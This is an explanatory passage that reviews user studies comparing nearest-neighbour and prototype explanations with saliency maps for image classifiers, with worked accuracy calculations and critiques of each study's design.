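Researchers have compared examples with saliency maps directly, but with a different display from the sorted grid and a different task. In the best-known experiment, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a classifier's label for a picture was right. Some participants saw a heatmap, and others saw the picture's three nearest neighbours among the training images.

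### How the method picks three images

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the picture through the network and keep the output of the last convolutional layer, a long list of numbers.
2. Do the same for every training image in the class that the network predicted.
3. Measure the distance from the picture's list to each of the others.
4. Show the three training images with the smallest distances.

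The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, also called L2:

d(x, t) = √(sum over all i of (zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(t))²),

where x is the new picture, t is a training image and zᵢ is the i-th number in the list. The husky in snow had features of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the classifier labelled it "wolf". Five training images might lie at these distances from it:

| Training image | Snow | Long muzzle | Husky markings | Distance |
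|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Wolf B | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Husky | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.26 |
| Wolf C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Wolf D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.29 |

The display would show wolves A, B and C. The training husky is closer than wolf C, but the method leaves it out because the network predicted "wolf".

The distance counts every feature equally, whereas the classification score multiplies each feature by a weight. In the network for Peeky and Stretchy, changing the background moved the features almost as far as changing the leg positions did, but had no consistent effect on the score. Pictures can therefore be neighbours because they share something that doesn't consistently affect the score, so if all three neighbours have the same background, that is weak evidence that the classifier relies on it.

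The choice of layer matters too. Nguyen and colleagues picked the last convolutional layer because it worked best of four in a pilot study. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, built a nearest-neighbour classifier from a network's features and found that the layer could have a large effect on its accuracy. (Other methods rank training images by how much they influenced the trained model, which is a different question from how similar they are.)

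Unlike a sorted grid, a display of nearest training examples shows only images from the predicted class, and the user needs a new set of neighbours for each picture.

### Five groups, two kinds of pictures

The researchers tested 320 lay people online. Of these, 161 judged photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and 159 judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Each person judged 30 pictures under one of five conditions. Everyone saw the picture, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and one group saw nothing else. Two groups also got a saliency map, either from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a limited set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score. A fourth group got a heatmap from a network that finds the main object in a photograph and is independent of the classifier. The fifth got the three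 nearest neighbours.

Before each question, all five groups also saw a short definition of the label and three random training images that the network had correctly put in that class with at least 90% confidence. These images are much like those in the end column of a sorted grid. The neighbours group therefore saw six examples, and the other groups saw three. The experiment measures what the nearest images add to the random ones, not how much examples help compared with none.

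| Condition | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the main-object heatmap, which is made without reference to the classifier. The researchers don't list a significant advantage for neighbours over confidence alone, although that gap was just as large. Grad-CAM hardly improved on the main-object heatmap. On dog images, people did significantly worse with neighbours or extremal perturbation than with confidence alone.

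These percentages depend heavily on the mix of pictures. The network had labelled only a third of them correctly. Another third were ordinary photographs it had mislabelled, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make it fail. Someone who answered "no" every time would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine learning researchers. The six shown nearest neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five shown Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. With so few people, the gap could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the spread within each group, runs from about 2 points in favour of Grad-CAM to 19 in favour of neighbours. No expert group saw confidence scores alone. Still, the experts with neighbours scored almost exactly the same as the lay people with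 neighbours, so knowing how the explanation worked doesn't seem to have helped much.

### Contrast with the wrong class

The researchers attribute the ImageNet result to the contrast between an image and its neighbours when the label is wrong. In one of their examples, the network labels a bee-eater "lorikeet". The nearest lorikeets in the training set have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacks, so a person who knows neither species can see the mismatch. A heatmap for "lorikeet" highlights the bird, as it would if the label were right.

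The detailed results mostly fit this account. When the network mislabelled an ordinary photograph with low confidence, people shown nearest neighbours rejected the label 88.6% of the time, compared with 77.6% for Grad-CAM and 78.6% for confidence alone. But people shown extremal perturbation heatmaps rejected it 86.4% of the time, so at least one kind of heatmap was nearly as useful in these cases, and contrast can't explain that result.

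Neighbours also helped people accept correct labels that the network had assigned with low confidence. When an animal was partly hidden, for instance, the neighbours showed what the rest of it looked like. They had no advantage in cases of medium difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues examined the medium-difficulty pictures that people with neighbours got wrong and found that, among those the network had misclassified, about 63% had a debatable official label.

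Nearest training examples help a viewer catch a wrong prediction only if the viewer can see how they differ from the picture. They are the members of the predicted class most similar to the picture by the network's measure, so with dog breeds they can be almost indistinguishable from the true breed, as with a Gordon setter beside a mountain dog. The display can then seem to confirm the wrong prediction.

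Comparing how often people accepted right and wrong labels separates their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones from a general tendency to say yes. The figures below are for ordinary photographs and exclude adversarial ones.

| Pictures and display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 49 |
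| ImageNet, neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 53 |
| Dogs, confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 17 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 17 |
| Dogs, neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 13 |

Seeing the nearest training examples made people better at telling right labels from wrong ones on ImageNet. On dog images, it made them more willing to accept any label and worse at telling right from wrong.

### Worse on dogs in the test, best on dogs in practice

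Nguyen and colleagues also report that neighbours were the best of all the displays on natural dog photographs, at 82.9%. That seems to contradict the 57.2% in the first table, but the two figures weight the same behaviour differently. If c is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly, then

accuracy = c × (share of right labels accepted) + (1 − c) × (share of wrong labels rejected).

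On dogs, people shown neighbours accepted 4.4 points more of the correct labels than people shown confidence alone, but rejected 8.7 points fewer of the wrong ones. Neighbours therefore improve overall accuracy only when 4.4c is larger than 8.7(1 − c), where c is the share of labels the classifier gets right. This requires the classifier to be right about two-thirds of the time or more, and in the experiment it was right a third of the time. The adversarial dogs accounted for most of the loss, since all of them had wrong labels. The published averages imply that people rejected about 58% of those labels with neighbours and 68% with confidence alone.

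To calculate the 82.9%, the researchers dropped the adversarial pictures and sorted the rest into six groups by whether the label was right and how difficult the case was. They then weighted people's accuracy in each group by how common such pictures are in the full dataset. About 71% of dog pictures are easy and correctly labelled. People accepted 97.5% of these labels with neighbours and 86.7% with confidence alone, a difference that adds 7.7 points to the weighted average. Small losses in other groups offset a little over one point of that gain. With the same weights, accuracy with confidence alone is roughly 76.5%.

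Both results hold, but the second is less impressive than it looks. The published figures imply that the classifier was right on about 83% of the pictures in the weighted mix, so someone who accepted every label would have done as well as the participants shown nearest neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these participants' 82.9% accuracy also beats the 81.1% of an automatic rule that accepts any label above a fixed confidence. That comparison isn't quite fair to the rule, because the researchers scored it on the whole dataset, including pictures at in-between levels of confidence that no participant saw.

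The relevant figure depends on which predictions a person checks. Someone who reviews every output of a decent classifier sees roughly the weighted mix. If they review only the cases that another check has flagged, the mix may be closer to the experiment's, and the neighbours would then hinder them on dog images.

### When the task is to predict the classifier

The advantage over saliency maps also depends on the task. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested forward prediction with 160 people, who saw a photograph and two categories and had to say which one the network had chosen. Some were natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify.

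In this study, each participant in the examples group saw four images, two from each category. These were not nearest neighbours. The researchers chose them by computer so that a simulated learner shown all four would give the network's answer a probability of more than 80%. Other groups saw saliency maps, both examples and maps, or neither.

Folke and colleagues published the coefficients of a statistical model of the answers. Converting them to probabilities with the sigmoid function gives the following accuracies for a typical participant:

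| Condition | Network right | Network wrong, standard photograph | Network wrong, natural adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Saliency maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Without help, people mostly assumed that the network recognized the same thing in the picture as they did, so their answers were nearly perfect when it was right and much worse than chance when it was wrong. Saliency maps corrected this assumption more than examples did, and lowered accuracy less when the network was right. The researchers suggest that the maps helped by showing that the network was responding to strange parts of the picture. This agrees with Müller's finding that saliency maps help with tasks about the model mainly when its prediction is wrong.

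This result is consistent with the ImageNet study. Participants there could check the label against the picture, and examples of the predicted class helped them do it. In the study by Folke and colleagues, most people presumably knew what was in the photograph. They had to work out how a network could have classified it as something else, and four good examples of an accordion and a vacuum cleaner don't explain that very well.

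Nearest neighbours can help with forward prediction too. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to look at labelled images from two classes and predict whether a classifier would get each one right. Information about an image's neighbours improved their predictions, and the improvement could be related to how similar the neighbours were to the image. There were also signs that the neighbours changed what people thought the image showed, which is a problem if a person is meant to be an independent check on the classifier.

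### Patches instead of whole images

Later studies tried to compare the picture with examples more precisely. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested two saliency methods and two classifiers that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are small patches stored from the training images. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. Most used photographs of birds, which few participants could identify, and they hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

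In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. With ProtoPNet, one of the prototype classifiers, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones. By the measure used above, the gap was about 5 points for Grad-CAM and 20 for ProtoPNet.

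In the main task, participants saw explanations for four candidate classes and chose the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. When the classifier was right, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, the other prototype classifier. This reversed the earlier order. When the classifier was wrong, Grad-CAM users chose correctly 26.4% of the time, no better than chance.

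The classifiers behind the explanations differed, and each method had its own simplified screen, so the results don't directly compare heatmaps with examples. *HIVE* also compared every method with chance rather than with a group that saw no explanations, because the labels were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for answering. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the screens split the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each one matched, which is not how these classifiers reach a decision.

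Participants rated how alike each prototype and its matching region were, and for ProtoTree their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the classifier's similarity scores. In any display based on similarity, what is close in the network's features may therefore not look close to a person, although the contrast explanation assumes that it usually does.

The classifiers in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) first find the 50 training images nearest to the picture. They then rank these again by how well five pairs of small patches match, and predict the most common class among the top 20. Users see five of those 20 images whole, with the matching patches marked. Unlike the neighbours in the 2021 study, these images help determine the prediction.

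In accept-or-reject experiments with about 700 people, on ImageNet and bird images, users found these marked examples more useful than plain neighbours. The marks also helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than any other display in the study. Marked examples show people where to look, as a heatmap does, and what to compare, as a neighbour does. However, the study did not test saliency maps, so it adds no new evidence on how plain neighbours compare with them.

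### Neighbours from several classes

All these displays of neighbours can leave out a close alternative class, as the wolf table left out the husky. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by showing the nearest training image from each of the classifier's five most probable classes. A user deciding whether a bird is a Caspian tern then also sees other terns, and may notice that one is a better match.

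One user study tested 60 people on birds. Thirty-three saw five nearest training examples from the predicted class, and the other 27 saw one from each of five classes. Half the labels were wrong.

| Neighbours shown | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted class | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One from each of five classes | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

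When shown neighbours from only one class, people accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong labels. With the new display, people were more sceptical and also better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong labels grew from 13 percentage points to 29.

But the improvement in overall accuracy again depends on how often the classifier is right. It was right on 88.6% of the full set of test pictures. If people behaved the same way on that full set, they would score about 83% with neighbours from one class and 76% with neighbours from five. The five-class display gives more correct answers only if the classifier is right less than about 71% of the time. It may still be the better choice where missing an error does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. People might also grow less suspicious once they noticed that most labels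 were right. The experiment had no group with saliency maps or with confidence scores alone.

Other work supports the worry that examples persuade people to accept wrong predictions. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments with 349 people in which examples made a classifier's mistakes seem more correct. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports in its overview of user studies that explanations based on examples often increased people's reliance on predictions, including wrong ones.

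*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people had to spot deceptive texts with the help of two nearest neighbours, a heatmap over the words or a heatmap that marked words at random. All three reliably improved people's decisions. Since even random marks helped, part of the benefit of an explanation may come from making people look more carefully, though this experiment used texts rather than images. In the 2021 image study, the main-object heatmap served as a check on this and brought no overall benefit. The study had no equivalent check for neighbours, such as showing three extra images chosen at random from the predicted class.

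*When more precision is worse* (2026) tests whether people can recognise close similarity as a fault. Participants see a railway scene that an AI system has labelled "dangerous" or "not dangerous", followed by five images that activate the system in a similar way, and rate how well the system has done its job. The instructions warn that images can be too similar, because a system that matches a scene in every detail may not recognise the same danger in a different setting. In the experiments on birds and dogs, by contrast, a close match could only count in favour of the label.

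### Catching a wrong prediction is not finding a bias

None of the accept-or-reject studies tested whether people learned what a classifier relies on. If a classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf" and the nearest examples shown are three training images of wolves in snow, anyone who knows the breed will reject the label, but they may not consider whether the classifier relied on the snow.

A bias can also lead to correct predictions. A classifier that relies on snow will label most wolves correctly if most of them stand in snow. Users accept those labels, as the task requires, and don't notice the bias. Even if they judged every such label correctly, that would be no evidence that they could predict how the classifier would label a wolf on grass.

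To find the snow bias from nearest training examples, a user would have to compare the neighbours of many wolf and husky images. This would amount to building an example grid piece by piece, but without the classifier scores used to sort it.

The 76.1% for neighbours against 72.6% for Grad-CAM is therefore evidence about checking labels on everyday objects. We can't use it to infer how a saliency-map group would have performed in the study by Sixt and colleagues, which didn't include one.

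### What people say they prefer

Which explanations people prefer is a separate question. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to compare explanation methods for images, text, audio and sensor data. Participants preferred examples in every area except judging the sentiment of a text, where they preferred to have the important words marked.

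That preference isn't universal. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites later work in which people preferred concepts to both heatmaps and examples. In Buçinca and colleagues' study of high-fat meals, preferences also changed with the task.

Examples can also change how people feel about a system. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested examples with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where a program tries to recognise what people draw. When the program failed, people who saw typical drawings of the intended object felt that they understood the program better and thought it more capable, though this does not mean they could predict its output better.

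Participants in the *HIVE* studies struggled to tell right predictions from wrong ones using the explanations they were given, but still said they would give up some accuracy to have them. At the end of the studies, Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants chose it over one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones, such as driving.

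Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the kind of display that participants in the 2020 survey had preferred. In their study, participants had to say which of four scene categories a network had chosen for a photograph. One group saw ten example images that the network had assigned to each category. These examples are closer to the end column of a sorted grid than to nearest neighbours, because they don't depend on the photograph. Three other groups saw lists of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", with the points that each concept adds to or subtracts from a category's score.

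People were right 60.0% of the time with examples and 64.8% with eight concepts, where guessing would give 25%. The study had 125 participants in four groups. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 9 points in favour of examples to 18 in favour of concepts, which is too wide to show which display helped more. The researchers conclude that concepts offer "little to no advantage". The only preference they asked about was the number of concepts, so we don't know which display people liked better. People took 11.6 seconds per photograph with examples and 17.4 with concepts, but those with concepts also had to tick off each one they could see.

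## What saliency maps add to images shown with predictions

To measure what heatmaps add to images shown with predictions, researchers compare heatmaps with a condition that shows only the images and predictions. A study that replaces heatmaps with nearest neighbours can show only which of those two displays works better.

### Heatmaps beside similar training images

Alqaraawi and colleagues used this design in their cat-and-horse study. Each of the 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted the network's output for 14 photographs. Each photograph was shown with 12 labelled training images that were close to it in the network's features. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each training image, and half, assigned independently, saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest scores. Nobody saw a saliency map for the photograph whose output they had to predict.

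The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's score for "cat" or "horse" backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. With the settings in this study, a unit with a share of 1 whose inputs contributed +3, +1 and −2 would pass back 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which still add up to 1. Pixels with a negative share count as evidence against that animal being in the image.

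Participants with saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without them (P = 0.045). The difference is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs, and its rough 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 11 percentage points. The scores made no significant difference, with or without maps. Participants with maps were no more confident than the others.

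Both groups did poorly. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so always answering "yes, it will find it" would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know these proportions and couldn't have relied on that strategy, but the comparison shows how little they had learned about the network, even with maps.

The maps' small benefit may have come almost entirely from cases where the network was wrong. Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4% when the network was right, 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one. Alqaraawi and colleagues give different figures for the two kinds of mistake in their conclusion, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for participants who saw maps. If so, those without maps must have scored about 45% and 30%, and both groups about 79% when the network was right. This would fit Müller's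 finding that maps mainly help when the model is wrong. But Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about types of outcome, partly because it included no photographs in which the network correctly reported nothing.

Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. The researchers separated features a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as ears, legs and fur, from general properties of the picture, such as colour, lighting and background. The first kind made up 83.9% of the features listed by people who saw maps and 54.6% of those listed by people who didn't. For horses, people who saw maps mentioned legs, tails and bellies more often, and colour and background less often.

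Because these figures are shares, they don't show whether the maps made people overlook colour or just led them to list more body parts. The researchers also didn't establish which features the network used, so we can't tell whether the lists are correct. If maps do draw attention away from colour, they could make a colour bias harder to find.

Even a correct list of features might not have been enough to predict the network's output. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a saliency map doesn't show whether the score would fall by 0.1 or 0.6 if a highlighted feature were missing, or how features combine.

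### The best case: a bias in the background

The strongest evidence for saliency maps comes from experiments by Colin and colleagues. They collected data from 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed the screening, and divided them among three sets of pictures. In each experiment, about 30 people saw only pictures and predictions, about 30 also saw a heatmap unrelated to the classifier, and six other groups each saw one kind of saliency map.

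In each of three rounds, every participant studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Participants could still look at the first five during the test, but the new pictures had no maps. The classifier was wrong on half the pictures, so a participant who named the right animal each time would have scored 50%.

One classifier, like the one built by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, participants who had seen only pictures and predictions got 62.9% right, and those who had also seen Grad-CAM maps got 84.1%. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it on 26% of trials without maps and on 68% with them. Most of the benefit appeared after five pictures, when the scores were 55.7% and 77.6%.

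The table gives the average over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a result significantly better than predictions alone.

| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
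| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

(Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one.)

The unrelated heatmap marked whatever tends to catch the eye in a picture. People who saw it did slightly worse than people who saw no heatmap when the images were huskies and foxes, and slightly better when they were leaves. These differences are too small and inconsistent to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control still makes it unlikely that Grad-CAM helped merely because any heatmap makes people look harder.

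The unrelated heatmap may not be a neutral control. It highlights what catches the eye, which in a photograph of a husky is usually the dog, so it would steer people away from the snow. The main result doesn't depend on this, because Grad-CAM's advantage over no heatmap (21 points) was nearly as large as its advantage over the unrelated heatmap (24 points).

This study is good evidence that people can learn how a biased classifier behaves by using a real saliency method. It also has the separate comparison group that the original husky-and-wolf study lacked.

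The snow example is also close to ideal for a heatmap because the snow and the dog are in different parts of the picture, so a map that highlights the snow and leaves the dog dark almost gives the bias away. A computer test in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) used a similarly convenient bias, with a network that had learned to associate a white square in the corner of a picture with the label "automobile". On pictures with the square, the strongest point of the map fell on that corner 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, it still fell there 56% of the time for the gradient map and 92% for Grad-CAM.

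The baseline in the husky experiment was also much weaker than a sorted grid. People without maps saw 15 pictures in total, five per round, in no particular order and without scores. A grid like the one Sixt and colleagues used would have shown them 50 at once. If the classifier relied only on the background, one end of the grid would be full of snow and the other full of grass, which might be as obvious as a heatmap. Grad-CAM's 21-point gain was therefore over a handful of labelled pictures, and we don't know how much of it would remain if people already had a grid.

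### Fine details and confusing foxes

The leaf classifier separated two plant families that Colin and colleagues chose because overall leaf shape didn't distinguish them. It seemed to rely on the veins or the edges. Three kinds of map helped significantly, but not the same three as for huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, one of the least useful maps there, was among the best for leaves.

Colin and colleagues suggest that which saliency map works best depends on the size of the feature. A plain gradient map shows a large area such as snow as scattered specks, but this matters little when the feature is as thin as a vein. Grad-CAM and occlusion highlight larger blocks, so they mark a snowy background clearly but are too coarse for veins. This is a problem for anyone looking for an unknown bias, because they would need to know roughly how big the feature is before choosing a map.

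The explanation is plausible for huskies and wolves, where the methods differed widely. On leaves, the plain gradient beat Grad-CAM by only about two points, so only one of them passing the significance test is weak evidence of a real difference. SmoothGrad helped significantly in both experiments, so it is the safest choice on these results.

The third classifier was an ordinary ImageNet network that often confused red foxes with kit foxes. None of the six maps significantly improved people's predictions, and Grad-CAM, the best map for huskies and wolves, had the lowest average.

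Colin and colleagues argue that a saliency map shows people where to look but not what the classifier detects there, which is also the problem when a map highlights a husky's face. People can work out what the classifier detects when the important regions of the two classes look very different, as with snow and grass, but not when both regions are fox ears.

To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes were, using a metric that approximates human judgments of similarity. For Grad-CAM, the similarity was 0.24 for huskies and wolves, 0.31 for leaves and 0.38 for foxes, so the maps helped less as the regions became more alike. Across all methods and pictures, maps also tended to be less useful when the similarity was higher.

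The Integrated Gradients result doesn't fit this pattern. The regions it highlighted were more alike for leaves (0.41) than for foxes (0.39), yet it helped with leaves and not with foxes. The three sets of pictures also differed in other ways. For example, the fox network may not have followed any rule simple enough for people to learn from 15 pictures, with or without a map. A better test would use one set of pictures and plant either an obvious feature or a subtle one in the same place.

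The researchers also checked whether the maps' faithfulness to the classifier or their complexity could explain the failure on foxes. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels each map marked as most important and recording how much the classifier's score fell. Neither factor explained the failure, and more faithful maps were, if anything, slightly less useful to people.

### Two biases with one heatmap

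We can see without an experiment that location isn't always enough. Suppose two classifiers sort pictures of toys, one by colour and the other by shape. Both use the same two feature maps, one for red surfaces and one for round outlines. For a picture with a red ball at top left, both maps have a 4 in the top-left cell and zeros in the other three.

For the colour classifier, Grad-CAM gives the red map a weight of 1 and the round map a weight of 0. For the shape classifier, the weights are the other way round:

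colour: ReLU(1 × A_red + 0 × A_round) = 4 at top left, 0 elsewhere

shape: ReLU(0 × A_red + 1 × A_round) = 4 at top left, 0 elsewhere.

The two heatmaps are identical, and they would be for other red balls too. Pictures of a red cube and a blue ball would tell the two classifiers apart, because the colour classifier gives the cube a high score and the ball a low one, while the shape classifier does the reverse. Their heatmaps would also differ, but the scores are enough to identify each classifier.

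A score-sorted grid uses this kind of evidence. The toys at the high end would all be red but vary in shape in the colour classifier's grid, and all be round but vary in colour in the shape classifier's grid. But if the supply contained only red balls and blue cubes, the two grids would look the same, and so would the heatmaps.

The heatmap is still useful because it excludes the table under the toy and the wall behind it. A grid can't exclude the table if red balls always happen to be on a wooden one, because grids can't separate attributes that always occur together. The limitation of heatmaps is that they can't separate attributes that share the same pixels.

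Sixt and colleagues built such an overlap into Peeky and Stretchy, and they note that race and gender overlap in the same way in pictures of faces. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that overlap can extend over an entire photograph, for example with background texture or a colour cast.

That study describes a method called SpRAy that gets around the problem. It can calculate which patterns matter in a deeper layer of the network, where different channels may respond to texture and colour, rather than which pixels matter. It then groups pictures for which the network relied on similar patterns. Someone still has to look at each group and work out what its pictures share, much as they would with a grid.

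Fel, who jointly led the experiments on huskies, leaves and foxes, similarly concludes in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024) that saliency maps are sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. The thesis then presents CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts from a network and estimates how important each one is, to show what the network has recognised as well as where.

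### A map that gives away the answer

People may also fail to use the information that a map does contain. Im, Andreas and Zhou tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) with an "oracle", an artificial map designed to reveal the answer. They divided 43 people with machine learning experience among seven groups. One group saw no maps, and each of the others saw one type of map (SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or oracle), either only while learning or also during the test.

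Participants compared two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One worked as intended, but the researchers had trained the other on mislabelled pictures, so it detected cars, vans and trucks. After studying 32 images with both models' predictions and confidence, participants judged which model was more likely to be right about new images. The oracle's saliency maps highlighted objects according to simple rules, and the difference between the two models' maps always showed which model was right.

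| Maps shown | While learning only | While learning and in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

The group without maps appears in both columns for comparison. No group with maps differed significantly from it after correction for multiple comparisons. Each group had only about six people, so this is weak evidence that maps don't help. For SmoothGrad during learning, the data are compatible with a benefit of anywhere from zero to about 25 points.

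The oracle result is more informative because participants still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, even though the maps encoded the answer. Im and colleagues report that participants interpreted the oracle maps in widely different ways, despite the simple rules behind them. People therefore need to learn how to read a saliency map, even when it is accurate.

The researchers also asked participants to describe the models. Five of the 12 people with artificial "oracle" maps mentioned that one model mistook other vehicles for buses or trains. One of the six people without maps mentioned this, as did three of the 24 with real maps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, so only the artificial maps led to an improvement.

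In a second task, the same people predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. The answers followed a simple pattern in which blurring didn't make the model detect a bus or train if it had detected none in the original. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. If maps had no effect, a difference this large would occur only about 0.2% of the time, though this was one of several comparisons.

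Participants reported that they mostly tried to read an answer from each map when they had maps during the test, but more often compared the new picture with similar examples when they had maps only while learning. The maps may have made the bias harder to see by keeping attention on one picture at a time, since a bias is a pattern across many pictures.

### Rankings of maps and the wider record

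Developers often choose between saliency methods by scoring their maps on mathematical tests. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared these scores with what people could do with the maps. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw one kind of map. The maps came from Grad-CAM, LIME (which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had used on huskies and wolves) and guided backpropagation (which mostly traces edges).

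Participants saw three photographs with maps for each of 12 classes, then estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly. Estimates were off by about 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Grad-CAM was significantly better than both. But guided backpropagation had the best result on four of the seven mathematical measures, and people trusted all three kinds of map about equally, so technical scores and users' trust are not reliable signs that a map helps.

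Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so their study ranks the three methods without showing that any of them adds something to plain photographs. There is reason to doubt that any does, because participants wrongly predicted whether the classifier would be correct on 37% to 40% of the photographs. The classifier, ResNet-50, labels roughly three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the study's photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong on only about a quarter of them.

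These mixed results are typical of the field. Of the 68 user studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Maps improved at least one measure of performance in 26 of these, made no difference to at least one in 33, and made at least one worse in 14. (Some studies count more than once because they had several outcomes.) These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

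Müller sees the most consistent benefits of saliency maps in finding biases and faults, citing eight publications, but these aren't eight independent confirmations. Two rely on interviews with professional developers, who said that maps helped them form and test ideas about a model. One is the original husky-and-wolf study, which was uncontrolled. Two more, the study by Colin and colleagues and the CRAFT study led by Fel, used the same kinds of task, with leaves and foxes. The evidence from the remaining studies is also mixed, especially where researchers didn't tell participants there was a bias to find.

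Müller also describes how maps can mislead people who are looking for a bias. In one experiment, participants couldn't always tell from a map whether a network was using the content of an image or a caption printed on it. This is evidence against the idea that maps suffice whenever the bias occupies its own part of the image. Developers may also stop searching after finding one apparent fault in a few examples.

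Saliency maps did worse than extended maps or other explanations in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them. The inventors of the rival method ran many of those studies and had an interest in showing it at its best. Still, maps combined with information about what the network recognised, often shown through example images, worked better than plain maps in every such comparison in the review. In the CRAFT study, saliency maps also helped people detect a bias less than concepts did. This is about the closest the review comes to comparing maps with examples for detecting bias.

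### No direct comparison with a sorted grid

As of December 2026, no published study seems to test a score-sorted grid directly against saliency maps. According to Sixt and colleagues, earlier experiments on bias discovery had mostly tested saliency maps, on data with one simple bias such as a background or a watermark. Their own study left saliency maps out. The studies of example-based explanations in Müller's review used similar images or prototypes, and the review doesn't describe any display as sorted by score.

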